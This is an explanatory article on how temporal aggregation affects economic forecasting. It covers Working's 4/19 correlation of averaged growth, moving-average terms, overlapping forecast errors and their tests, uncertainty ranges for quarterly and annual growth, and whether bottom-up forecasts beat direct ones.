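Growth in quarterly averages is correlated from one quarter to the next, even if monthly growth is unpredictable, because the triangular weights overlap. Second-quarter growth depends on monthly growth in months 2 to 6, and third-quarter growth on months 5 to 9, so months 5 and 6 count towards both. If output jumps in month 6, the jump raises only one month of the second quarter, so most of its effect on quarterly growth comes in the third.

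### Working's result

The statistician and commodity-market economist Holbrook Working gave the size of this correlation in a three-page paper, *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages* (1960). The five weights are enough to derive it. Suppose that monthly growth rates are independent, each with a variance of 1. The variance of quarterly growth is then the sum of the squared weights:

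1/9 + 4/9 + 1 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 19/9

Only the two shared months contribute to the covariance between the quarters. Month 5 has a weight of ⅔ in the second quarter and ⅓ in the third, and month 6 has the same weights in reverse, so the covariance is

⅔ × ⅓ + ⅓ × ⅔ = 4/9

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of 4/19, or 0.21.

For a period of m months, the variance is (2m² + 1)/(3m) and the covariance is (m² − 1)/(6m), so

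correlation = (m² − 1) / (2(2m² + 1))

The correlation is 0.247 for calendar years (m = 12) and approaches ¼ as m grows. Growth rates for quarters further apart have no monthly changes in common, so they are uncorrelated. End-to-end growth is uncorrelated even between neighbouring quarters, because each monthly change counts towards only one of them.

The natural benchmark for quarterly GDP growth is therefore a correlation of 0.21 between consecutive quarters, not zero. If quarterly growth rates were uncorrelated, monthly growth would have to be negatively correlated, with weak months tending to follow strong ones. Knüppel and Vladu treat monthly GDP growth as independent in their calculations and point out that this implies positively correlated quarterly growth.

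### Moving-average terms

A correlation between neighbouring periods that vanishes at longer distances is typical of a moving-average (MA) model, in which last period's shock also affects this period directly:

qₜ = μ + vₜ + b vₜ₋₁

Here q is quarterly growth, v is the quarterly shock and b is the MA coefficient. The correlation between growth in neighbouring quarters is b/(1 + b²), which equals 4/19 when b is about 0.22. According to Mamingi, averaging a random walk (a series whose changes are independent) generally adds an MA term to its changes, while sampling it at the end of each period leaves it a random walk.

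MA terms also appear when monthly growth is persistent, and then even end-to-end growth has one. Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanović (2018), in *Mixed frequency models with MA components*, work through the case in which a fraction r of each month's value carries over into the next. If G(t) is the sum of the latest three months and s is the monthly shock, then

G(t) = r³G(t−3) + s(t) + (1 + r)s(t−1) + (1 + r + r²)s(t−2) + (r + r²)s(t−3) + r²s(t−4)

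The last two shocks belong to the previous quarter, and with r = 0.5 their coefficients are 0.75 and 0.25. A regression on the previous quarter's growth alone therefore has errors that are correlated from one quarter to the next. More generally, if the monthly model uses p past values, the quarterly model has at most p MA terms after summing or averaging, and at most p − 1 if the quarterly figure is an end-of-quarter value.

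Forecasters often leave out the moving-average terms that temporal aggregation creates, because ordinary least squares can't estimate them and many past values can approximate them. Foroni and colleagues added these terms to MIDAS regressions for the United States. In the best cases, the mean squared error of forecasts one year ahead fell by 10 percent for GDP growth and 30 percent for business investment, but typical gains were smaller.

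If the averaging is the only source of dependence, an MA term helps very little. With b at 0.22, it lowers the MSE of a one-quarter-ahead forecast by about 5 percent compared with a constant. A forecaster who knows the monthly figures can use the carry-over to lower the MSE by 26 percent, but most of that information is lost in the quarterly averages.

The MA term is also hard to detect in annual data. Mamingi reports a study of US series in which a random walk described annual unemployment best, although a model with one MA term was also acceptable. This is unsurprising. With 40 annual growth rates, the standard error of an estimated correlation is about 0.16, so a true correlation of 0.25 would often be indistinguishable from zero.

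### Predictable averages of unpredictable series

Suppose an exchange rate follows a random walk from day to day. It averages 1.10 over a month but ends the month at 1.12. Nobody can predict whether it will rise or fall from 1.12, so the best forecast of next month's average is 1.12, the latest value. Next month's average will therefore probably be above this month's.

The table compares this forecast with a forecast of "no change in the average", which is 1.10 here. Its figures assume normally distributed changes with no trend. The direction counts as correct when the average moves the way the latest value implied.

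| Average | Correlation of successive changes | Reduction in MSE, percent | Correct direction, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter, from 3 monthly values | 0.211 | 26 | 67 |
| Year, from 12 monthly values | 0.247 | 44 | 73 |
| Month, from 21 daily values | 0.249 | 46 | 74 |
| Limit for very many values | 0.250 | 50 | 75 |

The reduction in MSE equals the share of the variance, R, that comes from changes in the earlier period. For a year, R is the 44 percent determined by the carry-over. The probability of getting the direction right is ½ + arcsin(√R)/π. The loss of accuracy from averaging daily exchange rates over a month is also sizeable in practice, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025).

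A model that correctly predicts the direction of a monthly average 70 percent of the time does worse than a forecast that simply uses the last day's price, even though that beats a coin toss. McCarthy (2023), in *Essays in Empirical Macroeconomics and Finance*, argues that researchers studying average exchange rates have tested models against too weak a benchmark, "no change in the average", which the models should beat by construction. The value at the end of the latest period is a better benchmark. Snudden, in *Predictability of Aggregated Time Series*, concludes more broadly that economists can learn less about the underlying process from the usual tests than they often assume.

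The predictability is real for anyone who needs to forecast the average itself, such as a firm that budgets at the average exchange rate. But it isn't evidence that the exchange rate is predictable. A trader can't profit from it, because currency trades at the current rate, not at last month's average.

For a growing series such as GDP, predicting a rise every quarter gets the direction right most of the time without any skill. A fairer test is whether forecasts correctly predict if growth will be above or below its average.

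Averaging can also misdate "structural shocks", such as an unexpected fall in oil supply, which economists study to explain economic fluctuations. They estimate these shocks from the part of the data that a model failed to predict. If oil prices jump on the last of a month's 21 trading days, the month's average reflects less than 5 percent of the jump. In a model of monthly averages, most of the shock will then appear in the following month, when traders already know about it.

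Snudden (2023), in *Don't Ruin the Surprise*, measured how much of these supposed surprises earlier daily data can predict. In simulations of a daily random walk, the previous month's daily values explained 46 percent of the variation in shocks from a monthly model without an MA term, in line with the table, and 39 percent when the model included one. Snudden then tested seven series of shocks from two widely used models of the oil market. Earlier daily prices and shipping rates were statistically significant predictors of all seven, explaining between 2 and 51 percent of the variation. Oil prices had already responded to the predictable part a month earlier.

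Snudden's abstract gives a much higher share, over 70 percent, but that figure comes from simulations, not the oil data. The highest simulated figure, 74 percent, is hard to accept because, at the setting that produced it, the formula for the daily data reduces to a random walk, which gave 39 percent in the simpler simulation. The oil results show a problem with the dating of shocks, but most of the variation in six of the seven series remained unpredictable.

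### Overlapping growth rates

Dependence is much stronger when the periods overlap. Neighbouring year-on-year rates share eleven of their twelve months, so if monthly growth is independent, their correlation is 11/12. The correlation falls by 1/12 for each additional month between them.

Knüppel and Vladu calculated the coefficient from regressing the monthly series of year-on-year rates on its own previous value. It is 0.917 if monthly growth rates are independent. It rises only to 0.969 if half of each month's deviation from average growth carries over into the next month, and to 0.987 if 80 percent does. A coefficient above 0.9 is therefore very weak evidence that monthly inflation is persistent. Knüppel and Vladu's estimates of monthly persistence in seasonally adjusted inflation were mostly small.

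The regression also gives bad forecasts at longer horizons. A coefficient of 0.917 implies that 35 percent of today's deviation from average inflation will remain after twelve months. If monthly growth is independent, none of it will remain, because the rate will cover twelve new months.

NIESR's GDP tracker follows growth over three months compared with the previous three. When a new figure comes out every month, successive figures are also correlated. Shifting the five triangular weights by one month gives a correlation of 16/19, or 0.84. A run of improving figures may therefore reflect a single good month.

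### Telling averaging from persistence

An economist who has the monthly levels can recalculate growth from the last month of each period. This removes the correlation if monthly growth is independent from one month to the next, but much of the correlation remains if monthly growth is persistent. The next table shows correlations between quarterly growth rates when a fraction r of monthly growth's deviation from its average carries over to the next month.

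| r | Period-average, next quarter | Period-average, two quarters apart | End-to-end, next quarter | End-to-end, two quarters apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.33 |

The second and fourth columns show that the correlation between growth rates two quarters apart does little to distinguish persistence from averaging, because averaging alone produces none and moderate persistence produces very little. With 40 years of quarterly data, the standard error is about 0.08, so an economist could detect the correlation of 0.28 in end-to-end growth but not the 0.06 in period-average growth.

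Another check is to compare the correlations at several frequencies. If averaging alone causes them, they should follow Working's formula as m changes. *Temporal aggregation of random walk processes and implications for economic analysis* reports that exchange-rate correlations at different frequencies are consistent with a time-averaged random walk.

Most countries have no monthly GDP levels, so an economist can only compare the quarterly correlation with 0.21. A correlation well above 0.21 suggests persistence, but one near 0.21 is ambiguous because persistence raises the correlation while temporary swings and measurement errors in the level lower it, and these effects may cancel.

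### Which forecast errors overlap

The errors of forecasts made at different dates are correlated when the forecasts miss the same events. Suppose a forecaster predicts inflation over the next twelve months at the end of each month. The December forecast covers January to December, and the January forecast covers February to the following January. If monthly growth rates are independent, the errors of even the best possible forecasts have a correlation of 11/12 from one month to the next. Forecasts made twelve months apart cover different months, so their errors are independent.

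All forecasts of one calendar year share the events between the last forecast date and the end of the year. If F₁ is an earlier forecast of the year's growth and F₂ a later one, then

outcome − F₁ = (outcome − F₂) + (F₂ − F₁)

The earlier error is the later error plus the revision. If the forecasts use all available information, the revision is uncorrelated with the later error, and the correlation between the two errors is the later RMSE divided by the earlier one. With the annual weights and independent monthly growth, errors in forecasts made at the start of the year and one month later have a correlation of 0.88. The correlation is 0.37 if the second forecast is made at midyear.

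For different calendar years, Krüger and Plett give two conditions, either of which makes a pair of errors independent. They consider forecasts made up to two years before the end of the target year:

- The target years are consecutive, and the forecast for the later year has a horizon of no more than 52 weeks.
- The target years are at least two years apart.

In both cases, the two forecasts' periods from forecast date to year-end don't overlap. In the first condition, the earlier year's forecast horizon doesn't matter because that year has ended before the forecaster makes the later forecast.

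Forecasts made 18 months before the end of each target year have correlated errors in consecutive years. The mid-2024 forecast of 2025 and the mid-2025 forecast of 2026 are both made before the second half of 2025, so events in those six months affect both errors. If monthly growth rates are independent, the correlation is 0.15. For forecasts made 24 months ahead, it is 0.247, the same as Working's correlation between the annual growth rates themselves, because neither forecast then uses any relevant information.

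Krüger and Plett derive their conditions by assuming that forecasters observe past growth without error. If past growth is measured with error, any two forecast errors may be correlated, because later data can change the estimate of growth in months that affect both forecast errors.

The overlap greatly reduces the independent evidence. Krüger and Plett's German data contain 1,307 forecasts but only 32 target years. If every forecast had a horizon of at most a year, the errors would form 32 independent clusters, one for each year, but longer horizons make neighbouring clusters dependent. Adding more forecasters for the same years would enlarge the dataset without adding another recession or recovery.

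### Testing forecasts with overlapping errors

To test whether two forecasters are equally accurate, economists usually follow Diebold and Mariano's 1995 method. For each forecast, they calculate the difference between the two forecasters' losses, such as their squared errors, then test whether the average difference is zero. Overlap makes the differences correlated, so the standard error has to include their covariances. For n forecasts, the variance of the average difference is approximately

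(1/n) × [C₀ + 2(C₁ + C₂ + … + C_K)]

where C₀ is the variance of the differences and C_k is the covariance between differences k forecasts apart. K is the largest distance at which forecasts still overlap. It is 11 for twelve-month-ahead forecasts made every month and 3 for four-quarter-ahead forecasts made every quarter. For a series with one forecast per calendar year, always made at the same horizon, K is 0 for horizons up to a year and 1 for horizons between one and two years.

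A test for bias needs the same correction. If monthly growth rates are independent, 240 twelve-month-ahead forecasts made over 20 years contain about as much information on bias as 20 independent forecasts. An ordinary t-test treats all 240 as independent, which makes the standard error about 3.5 times too small. The test would then reject unbiased forecasts 57 percent of the time instead of the intended 5 percent.

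Even with a correction, the result can depend on how the economist estimates the covariances. Krüger and Plett compared two sets of prediction intervals for US GDP growth. They mostly tested each horizon separately, with one observation a year and 36 to 42 per test. When they averaged the differences over all eight horizons, three versions of the test gave p-values of about 0.05 and the fourth gave 0.19. They don't think it is obvious which version is best in so short a sample. Read cautiously, the evidence for a difference in GDP forecasts is borderline. For inflation, all four versions gave p-values below 0.005.

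A real difference in accuracy is also easy to miss when there are few independent years. McCarthy found significant differences in accuracy between the growth forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank, the European Commission and the OECD for only a few countries. The organisations may forecast equally well, or the samples may be too short to show a difference.

Tests of efficiency check whether forecasters used the available information. If they did, and they aim to minimise the MSE, nothing they knew at the time should help to predict their errors. McCarthy lists regressions of the error on a constant, the forecast itself, past revisions and past errors. The test with past errors is valid only if the forecaster knew those errors when making the new forecast. In mid-2025, a forecaster predicting 2026 doesn't yet know the error in last year's forecast of 2025. A correlation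 of 0.15 between the errors for 2025 and 2026 is therefore compatible with full efficiency, and the test should use the error for 2024 instead of the one for 2025.

McCarthy cites an earlier study that found positive correlations between successive IMF forecast errors but did not test their significance. For forecasts made more than a year before the end of the target year, overlap alone could produce some of that correlation.

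Revisions to a calendar-year forecast avoid much of this dependence. A revision from March to April and one from April to May reflect different months' news, so efficient revisions are uncorrelated even though the forecast errors overlap heavily. If upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions, the forecaster is reacting too slowly. Researchers can test for this before the year's outcome is known.

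## Uncertainty ranges for quarterly and annual growth

Forecasters often publish a range around each forecast, such as one that should contain the outcome 80 percent of the time. If the monthly point forecasts are means, a weighted sum of them gives the quarterly forecast. The quarterly range cannot be calculated from the monthly ranges alone, because its width depends on whether the monthly errors tend to go in the same direction, which the monthly ranges do not show.

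### Adding ranges and ignoring correlation

When a forecaster predicts a quarter at the end of the previous one, its three months again have weights of 1, ⅔ and ⅓. If monthly growth is independent and each monthly error has a standard deviation of 1, the quarterly error has a standard deviation of 1.25. Adding up the weighted monthly standard deviations gives 2.0, which would be correct only if the errors were perfectly correlated, so that the first month's error determined the other two. Anyone who adds up the ends of the monthly ranges is assuming perfect correlation.

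The opposite mistake is to treat the errors as independent when they are correlated. In the earlier example with persistent growth (r = 0.5), this mistake gives a standard deviation of 1.30 instead of the correct 1.68.

If errors are normally distributed, an 80 percent range is the forecast plus or minus 1.28 standard deviations. The table shows what share of outcomes would actually fall within a range meant to contain 80 percent of them.

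| r | Monthly ranges added up, percent | Errors treated as independent, percent |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | over 99 | 92 |
| 0 | 96 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 68 |

Both mistakes get worse as the number of months grows. For a calendar-year forecast made at the start of the year, again with r = 0.5, the added-up range would contain 99 percent of outcomes, and the range that assumes independence would contain only 58 percent.

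*Enhanced Renewable Energy Forecasting and Operations through Probabilistic Forecast Aggregation* (2025) gives an example of both mistakes, although it adds up solar power across sites instead of growth across months. Treating the sites' errors as independent gave ranges about a tenth as wide as those from a method that allowed for correlation, and the 90 percent ranges contained at most 30 percent of outcomes at any time of day. Adding up the sites' quantiles gave ranges about twice as wide as that method's, and the 60 percent ranges contained 80 percent of outcomes.

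### Simulating whole paths

The correct procedure aggregates possible futures instead of ranges:

1. Draw a complete path of monthly growth from the joint forecast distribution. A path has one growth rate for every month still to come, and the later months depend on the earlier ones in the way the forecaster expects.
2. Put the known growth rates for past months in front of the path and apply the aggregation weights. Better still, convert the path to levels and calculate exact growth.
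3. Repeat this thousands of times and sort the results. The 10th and 90th percentiles are the ends of the 80 percent range.

In the monthly model with r = 0.5, a path might start with random shocks of −1.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Growth in the first month is then 1.2 below its forecast. In the second month it is 0.3 below, because half of the first month's shortfall carries over and the new shock offsets part of it. In the third month it is 0.35 above. Weighting these three deviations gives quarterly growth 1.28 below its forecast. Over many such paths, the 80 percent range is approximately the forecast plus or minus 2.15. Each end of the range typically varies by chance by about 0.03 with 10,000 paths and 0.13 with 500.

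When the errors are jointly normal and the weights are fixed, the formula w′Vw gives the same range without simulation. Simulation also works when the errors are skewed or when the forecaster wants to compute exact growth from levels.

*12.5 Prediction intervals for aggregates*, a section of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, uses 10,000 simulated paths to forecast total Australian gas production over six months. The simulated totals averaged 281.7, almost the same as the sum of the six monthly forecasts, 281.8. The 80 percent range for the total was 263 to 301.

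A simulation includes only the uncertainty that the forecaster puts into it. If every path uses the same estimated value of r, the range doesn't account for the possibility that the estimate is wrong. If statistical agencies are likely to revise the data for past months, the paths should include random revisions too. Leaving out either source of uncertainty usually makes the range too narrow.

### When each month has only its own distribution

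Some forecasting methods cannot produce paths. For example, fitting a separate regression for each horizon gives one distribution for next month and another for the month after, but not their joint distribution.

Suppose growth next month is equally likely to be −0.2, 0.1 or 0.4 percent, and growth the month after −0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 percent. If low growth always follows low growth, and high follows high, the two-month total is −0.3, 0.3 or 0.9 percent. If the lowest value in one month always goes with the highest in the other, the total is always 0.3 percent. The monthly distributions are the same in both cases.

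*Foundation Model Forecasts* (Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues, 2025) proves the general result that separate distributions for each period can't determine the probabilities of events that depend on the whole path. It also surveys recent time-series foundation models, which are large forecasting models trained on many datasets, and finds that two-thirds produce only single values or a separate distribution for each period. A user who wants a range for a quarter from such a model has to supply the correlations between months.

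A copula is a rule for combining separate distributions into a joint one. It specifies how likely high values in one month are to occur with high values in another, without changing the distribution for either month. In *Density forecast transformations*, Mogliani and Odendahl (2024) estimate this rule from a forecaster's record. For each past forecast, they find the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the outcome fell. An outcome at the 10th percentile was unexpectedly low. They then calculate the rank correlation of these percentiles between horizons, which shows whether forecasts that were too high for one month also tended to be too high for the next.

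To simulate a path, the computer draws one normal random number per month with those correlations and converts each number to a percentile. If the percentiles are 15, 30 and 45, the path consists of the 15th percentile of the first month's distribution, the 30th of the second month's and the 45th of the third month's. From there, the procedure is the same as before. (Strictly, a rank correlation of ρ corresponds to a correlation of 2 sin(πρ/6) between the normal numbers, but the two never differ by more than 0.02.)

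Allowing for correlation helps more when growth is more persistent. Mogliani and Odendahl calculate that with r = 0.6 and twelve months of growth added together, a forecaster who knows the correlations can use them to improve a standard accuracy score for distributions by about 7 percent, and scores that emphasise the tails by 15 to 18 percent. They also ran simulations in which the forecaster had to estimate the correlations from 50 quarters of past forecasts. With medium to high persistence, the gains for annual growth were about 3 to 7 percent overall and 5 to 15 percent in the tails. With low persistence, the copula did slightly worse than assuming independence, because estimating the correlations added noise.

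In tests on US data, the copula gave better quarterly forecasts than assuming independence for most of the randomly chosen pairs of monthly series. It also did better at turning monthly inflation forecasts into annual averages and quarterly GDP forecasts into annual ones. Independence is a weak benchmark, though, since macroeconomic forecast errors are usually correlated.

The normal copula can understate the risk of a very bad year because it makes extreme outcomes in different months less closely connected than they may be in a recession. Mogliani and Odendahl also keep its correlations constant over time. No copula can correct the monthly distributions, so if they are too narrow, the annual distribution probably will be too.

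*Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling* (2013) describes a simpler method that weather forecasters often use. They start with a set of joint forecasts from a physical model whose values need correcting. They draw corrected values for each variable separately, then arrange them in the same rank order as the original forecasts. An economist could do the same by taking the rank order from a simple monthly model's paths and the values from better monthly distributions. The result would depend on whether the simple model had the right correlations.

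### Calendar-year ranges from a quarterly survey

Clark, Ganics and Mertens (2024), in *Constructing Fan Charts from the Ragged Edge of SPF Forecasts*, build forecast paths from the average point forecasts in the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). The survey covers the current quarter and the next four, and, for US GDP growth, calendar years up to three years ahead. It doesn't cover individual quarters more than four quarters ahead, so they use a model to estimate those.

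It does this with a state-space model, the same type of model that estimates monthly GDP. The unobserved state is a full list of quarterly forecasts, and the measurement equation links them to the annual answers using the usual weights for annualised quarterly growth. Beyond a certain horizon, all quarterly forecasts equal a long-run average that can drift over time.

The weights can magnify rounding errors in the annual forecasts. In the third-quarter survey, respondents forecast every quarter that affects next year's growth except the last, which has a weight of only 1/16. If rounding makes the annual forecast 0.05 points too high, the model's estimate for that quarter has to rise by 0.8 points to match. Clark and colleagues therefore match the quarterly forecasts exactly but allow small errors in the annual ones.

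The ranges are based on how much forecasts have changed in the past, because a forecast's error is the sum of all later updates, including the final step from the last forecast to the outcome. In the simpler version of the model, respondents use their information efficiently, so updates are unpredictable from one survey to the next, but updates within a survey are correlated because the same news changes the forecasts for several quarters at once. The model estimates the covariance of these updates for every pair of horizons.

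To simulate a path, the computer goes through the future surveys one by one. At each survey, it draws a set of correlated updates, adds them to the forecasts and records growth in the quarter that has just ended. Errors in neighbouring quarters are correlated because they share some updates. The typical size of the updates varies over time, so the ranges can widen in a recession and narrow afterwards. One scale factor affects all horizons, and another affects only the current quarter and the next three. To allow for uncertainty about the model itself, Clark and colleagues simulate 100 paths from each of 3,000 sets of coefficients, then convert the resulting 300,000 paths into calendar-year figures.

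A second version lets past updates predict later ones, in case respondents react too slowly or are biased. It was about as accurate as the simpler version, which Clark and colleagues prefer. The next table shows the percentage of outcomes that fell inside the second version's range (its coverage) for quarterly forecasts made from 1990 to 2023. The simpler version's coverage was similar.

| Quarters ahead | GDP growth, 68 percent range | GDP growth, 90 percent range | Consumer price inflation, 68 percent range | Consumer price inflation, 90 percent range |
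|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 82 | 66 | 91 |
| 4 | 56 | 86 | 64 | 84 |
| 8 | 63 | 84 | 69 | 87 |
| 12 | 64 | 85 | 70 | 88 |
| 16 | 67 | 88 | 72 | 89 |

The inflation ranges were about right. The GDP ranges were too narrow, especially for the current quarter, although at seven or more quarters ahead the shortfall was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Coverage for single quarters doesn't test the correlations between quarters, which matter for annual growth. Clark and colleagues write in a note that the same patterns hold for forecasts of calendar-year figures, but they don't give the numbers. There is therefore less evidence for the annual ranges than for the quarterly ones.

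Clark and colleagues also compare their annual ranges with those of the Federal Reserve, whose policy committee publishes projections for growth from fourth quarter to fourth quarter. The Fed's range is the projection plus or minus the RMSE of various forecasters over the previous 20 years. If errors are roughly normal, it should contain about 68 percent of outcomes. From 2008 to 2023, outcomes rarely fell outside the Fed's ranges, which suggests they were too wide. Outcomes fell outside the narrower survey-based ranges fairly regularly. The survey-based ranges also reacted faster, widening soon after the 2008 financial crisis and again, briefly, in 2020. With only 16 years of data, Clark and colleagues did not test the difference formally.

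### Ranges from past annual errors

Forecasters can also estimate the uncertainty of annual growth directly, without modelling months or quarters. Krüger and Plett take annual forecasts as given and model their errors as a function of the forecast horizon. These errors already include the effects of correlated months, publication delays and data revisions, so none of these needs a separate estimate.

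Krüger and Plett take their German forecasts from ten institutions, including the Bundesbank and the IMF, and their US forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. The German data have 525 horizons, with an average of 2.5 forecast errors each. That is far too few to estimate a range for each horizon separately, so they assume that uncertainty changes smoothly, or at least never shrinks, as the horizon lengthens.

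In the version with the most assumptions, the errors are normal and their standard deviation follows an S-shaped curve:

σ(h) = θ₁ / [1 + exp(−(h − θ₂)/θ₃)]

Here h is the number of weeks to the end of the target year. The curve levels off at θ₁ for distant forecasts and reaches half that value at θ₂ weeks. A smaller θ₃ makes it steeper. It has the same shape as the German error curve described earlier, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

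A second version drops the curve and the normal distribution, and assumes only that errors are symmetric around zero and tend to be larger at longer horizons. A third also drops the assumption of symmetry. The table compares the ranges from these versions with ranges derived from the probabilities that respondents to the US survey assign to different outcomes. Each range should contain 80 percent of outcomes, and widths are in percentage points.

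| Method | German GDP, coverage | German GDP, width | US GDP, coverage | US GDP, width | US inflation, coverage | US inflation, width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors, S-shaped curve | 79 | 2.7 | 77 | 2.3 | 78 | 1.3 |
| Symmetric errors | 79 | 2.9 | 79 | 2.4 | 79 | 1.3 |
| No symmetry | 78 | 3.0 | 75 | 2.1 | 72 | 1.1 |
| Respondents' probabilities | – | – | 86 | 3.0 | 86 | 2.3 |

The simple assumptions help when there are only 30 to 40 target years. Respondents' own ranges are too wide, particularly late in the year, when much of the outcome is already settled. Part of the excess width may come from averaging the respondents' distributions, since disagreement between respondents makes the averaged distribution wider.

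These results somewhat overstate how well the error-based methods perform. Because the samples are short, Krüger and Plett constructed the ranges for each target year using the errors from all other years, including later ones that a forecaster could not have known.

Krüger and Plett give the example of a forecaster who in mid-September predicts German growth of 2.1 percent for the current year and 1.7 percent for the next. The 80 percent ranges are about 1.75 to 2.45 percent for the current year and −0.3 to 3.7 percent for the next. News reports often give the two forecasts side by side as if they were equally reliable, although the second range is more than five times as wide.

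The weights explain most of this difference. By mid-September, 15 weeks remain in the current year, and growth in each of them has a weight of at most 15/52 in the current year's growth. Next year's growth depends on the same 15 weeks, with weights of 37/52 to 51/52, and on all 52 weeks of next year. If weekly growth were independent and forecasters knew past growth exactly, the range for next year would be about eight times as wide as the range for the current year. The actual ratio is nearer six, presumably because publication delays and revisions add uncertainty about the current year.

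The width of the ranges depends only on the forecast horizon, so they don't widen in a crisis. In 2020, forecasts made before mid-March were far too high, and some made around the middle of the year were far too low. Many of the errors fell well outside the ranges.

### Choosing between paths and past errors

One set of simulated paths gives mutually consistent ranges for quarterly, calendar-year and fourth-quarter growth, whereas past calendar-year errors give a range only for calendar-year growth. But those past errors automatically reflect how forecast errors are correlated across periods. If a model gets these correlations wrong, its annual ranges can be inaccurate even when its quarterly ranges are accurate.

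The coverage figures above don't show which approach is more accurate, because Clark and colleagues report coverage for single quarters and used only data from before each forecast, while Krüger and Plett report it for whole years and also used later data.

In *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies*, Becker, Krüger and Schienle (2024) build ranges around the IMF's forecasts of annual growth and inflation, using the absolute errors of forecasts at the same horizon for the last 11 available years. The 80 percent range is the forecast plus or minus the third-largest of these errors, and the 50 percent range uses the sixth-largest. If a range would be narrower at a longer horizon than at a shorter one, they average the two.

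One competing method took its annual ranges from the forecast distribution of a model of quarterly growth and inflation with time-varying coefficients. From 2013 to 2023, both methods' ranges contained the actual outcome about as often as intended. On a score that penalises both wide ranges and misses, the IMF-based ranges did better for GDP growth. For inflation, the two methods did about equally well, except at the shortest horizon, where the IMF-based ranges did better. This compares whole forecasting systems, so better IMF point forecasts may explain some of the advantage.

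In theory, the simple rule should cover slightly less than the intended 80 percent of outcomes. If the new error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with the 11 old ones, it has a 9/12, or 75 percent, chance of being no larger than the third-largest old error. Eleven years of data from seven closely connected economies are not enough to detect such a small shortfall.

The ranking at the shortest horizon also depended on which data were used to measure outcomes. The quarterly model usually did better when Becker and colleagues used OECD figures instead of the IMF's. By autumn, little uncertainty about the current year remains, so small differences between two official measures of the same growth rate can change which method looks more accurate.

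## Whether to forecast by month and aggregate or to forecast the longer period directly

A forecaster who needs a figure for next year can predict each month and aggregate the results (a bottom-up forecast) or predict the year from a model fitted to past years (a direct forecast). If the forecaster knows exactly how the monthly series behaves, the bottom-up forecast is at least as accurate on average. In practice the monthly model is always somewhat wrong, so a simple annual model can do better.

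### The efficiency theorem

Amemiya and Wu, and separately Tiao, published early versions of this result in 1972. Wei extended the analysis to seasonal series later in the decade, and in 1982 Kohn examined when the past totals of a series are enough to forecast its next total efficiently. Lütkepohl dealt with several related series at once in *Forecasting temporally aggregated vector ARMA processes* (1986). In *Finite sample forecasting with estimated temporally aggregated linear processes* (2012), Grigoryeva and Ortega state the theorem for any weighted sum of a period's values, which covers totals, averages and end-of-period readings.

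Let Y be next quarter's total. The forecast with the smallest MSE is the mean of Y given what the forecaster knows, and the theorem is

MSE of E(Y | past months) ≤ MSE of E(Y | past quarterly totals)

Aggregation discards information, because the monthly figures can't be recovered from their totals. A forecaster with monthly data can add it up to get the quarterly data, so they could always make the same forecast as someone who has only quarterly data, and would depart from it only to lower the MSE.

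The size of the loss follows from the same argument. The error of the best monthly forecast is uncorrelated with anything the forecaster could have calculated from past months, including the direct forecast. Therefore

direct MSE = bottom-up MSE + average squared difference between the two forecasts

The two methods are equally accurate only if they always give the same forecast, which happens when past months matter only through their totals. *Asymmetric time aggregation and its potential benefits for forecasting annual data* (Kunst and Franses, 2014) gives two such cases. In one, each month equals the same month of the previous year plus a new shock, so the best forecast of the year is last year's total. In the other, a fixed seasonal pattern repeats every year with independent noise around it, so the best forecast is the sum of the twelve seasonal averages. End-of-quarter readings also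 lose nothing if next month's value depends only on this month's, because the latest reading then contains all the useful information.

How much accuracy a forecaster loses by aggregating the data first can depend on which periods are combined. Kunst and Franses consider a year in which each of the first two quarters equals its value a year earlier plus a shock, while the last two are pure noise. With shocks of variance 1, the MSE of the forecast for the year is 4 with quarterly data and 5.24 with annual totals. It is still 4 with half-year totals, because the two informative quarters fall in one half and the two noisy quarters in the other.

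### The loss when the level is a random walk

If a monthly level follows a random walk, the best forecast of its total over the next S months from monthly data is S times the latest value. For example, if the last three months were 100, 101 and 105, the forecast for the next quarter is 315, whereas a direct forecast that repeats last quarter's total is 306.

Since the first of the coming shocks affects all S months and the last only one, the bottom-up forecast has an error variance of 1² + 2² + … + S². The "same total" forecast also ignores the carry-over from the last period, which adds 1² + 2² + … + (S − 1)². A better direct forecast includes the moving-average term that averaging creates. Kunst and Franses derive a formula for its error variance, which gives the middle row of this table:

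| Forecast | Quarter, S = 3 | Year, S = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up | 14 | 650 |
| Best direct forecast | 18.1 | 1,080 |
| Same as last period's total | 19 | 1,156 |

The bottom-up forecast has a lower MSE than even the best direct forecast, by 23 percent for a quarter and 40 percent for a year. All of this advantage comes from the last month. Kunst and Franses point out that a forecaster who could keep only two figures for each year should keep the December figure and the total for the other eleven months, and would then use only the December figure in the forecast.

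The gain can be larger when monthly growth is persistent. With r = 0.5 in the monthly model used earlier, the error variance for period-average growth in the next quarter is 2.81 for the bottom-up forecast, 43 percent lower than the 4.90 for the best direct forecast.

These comparisons assume that the forecaster makes the prediction at the end of a quarter. A month later, a forecaster with monthly data knows the value for the first month of the new quarter, and in the random-walk case the error variance falls from 14 to 5. After another month it falls to 1. A model that uses only quarterly totals has no new data until the quarter ends, so its error variance stays at 18.1.

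### When the direct forecast does better

The theorem assumes that the forecaster has the right monthly model and knows its coefficients. Estimating the coefficients doesn't usually reverse the ranking by itself. According to Grigoryeva and Ortega, earlier work by Lütkepohl shows that estimation increases the advantage of monthly data, even where the two forecasts would otherwise be equally accurate. Twenty years of data contain 240 months but only 20 annual totals, so the monthly coefficient estimates are more precise.

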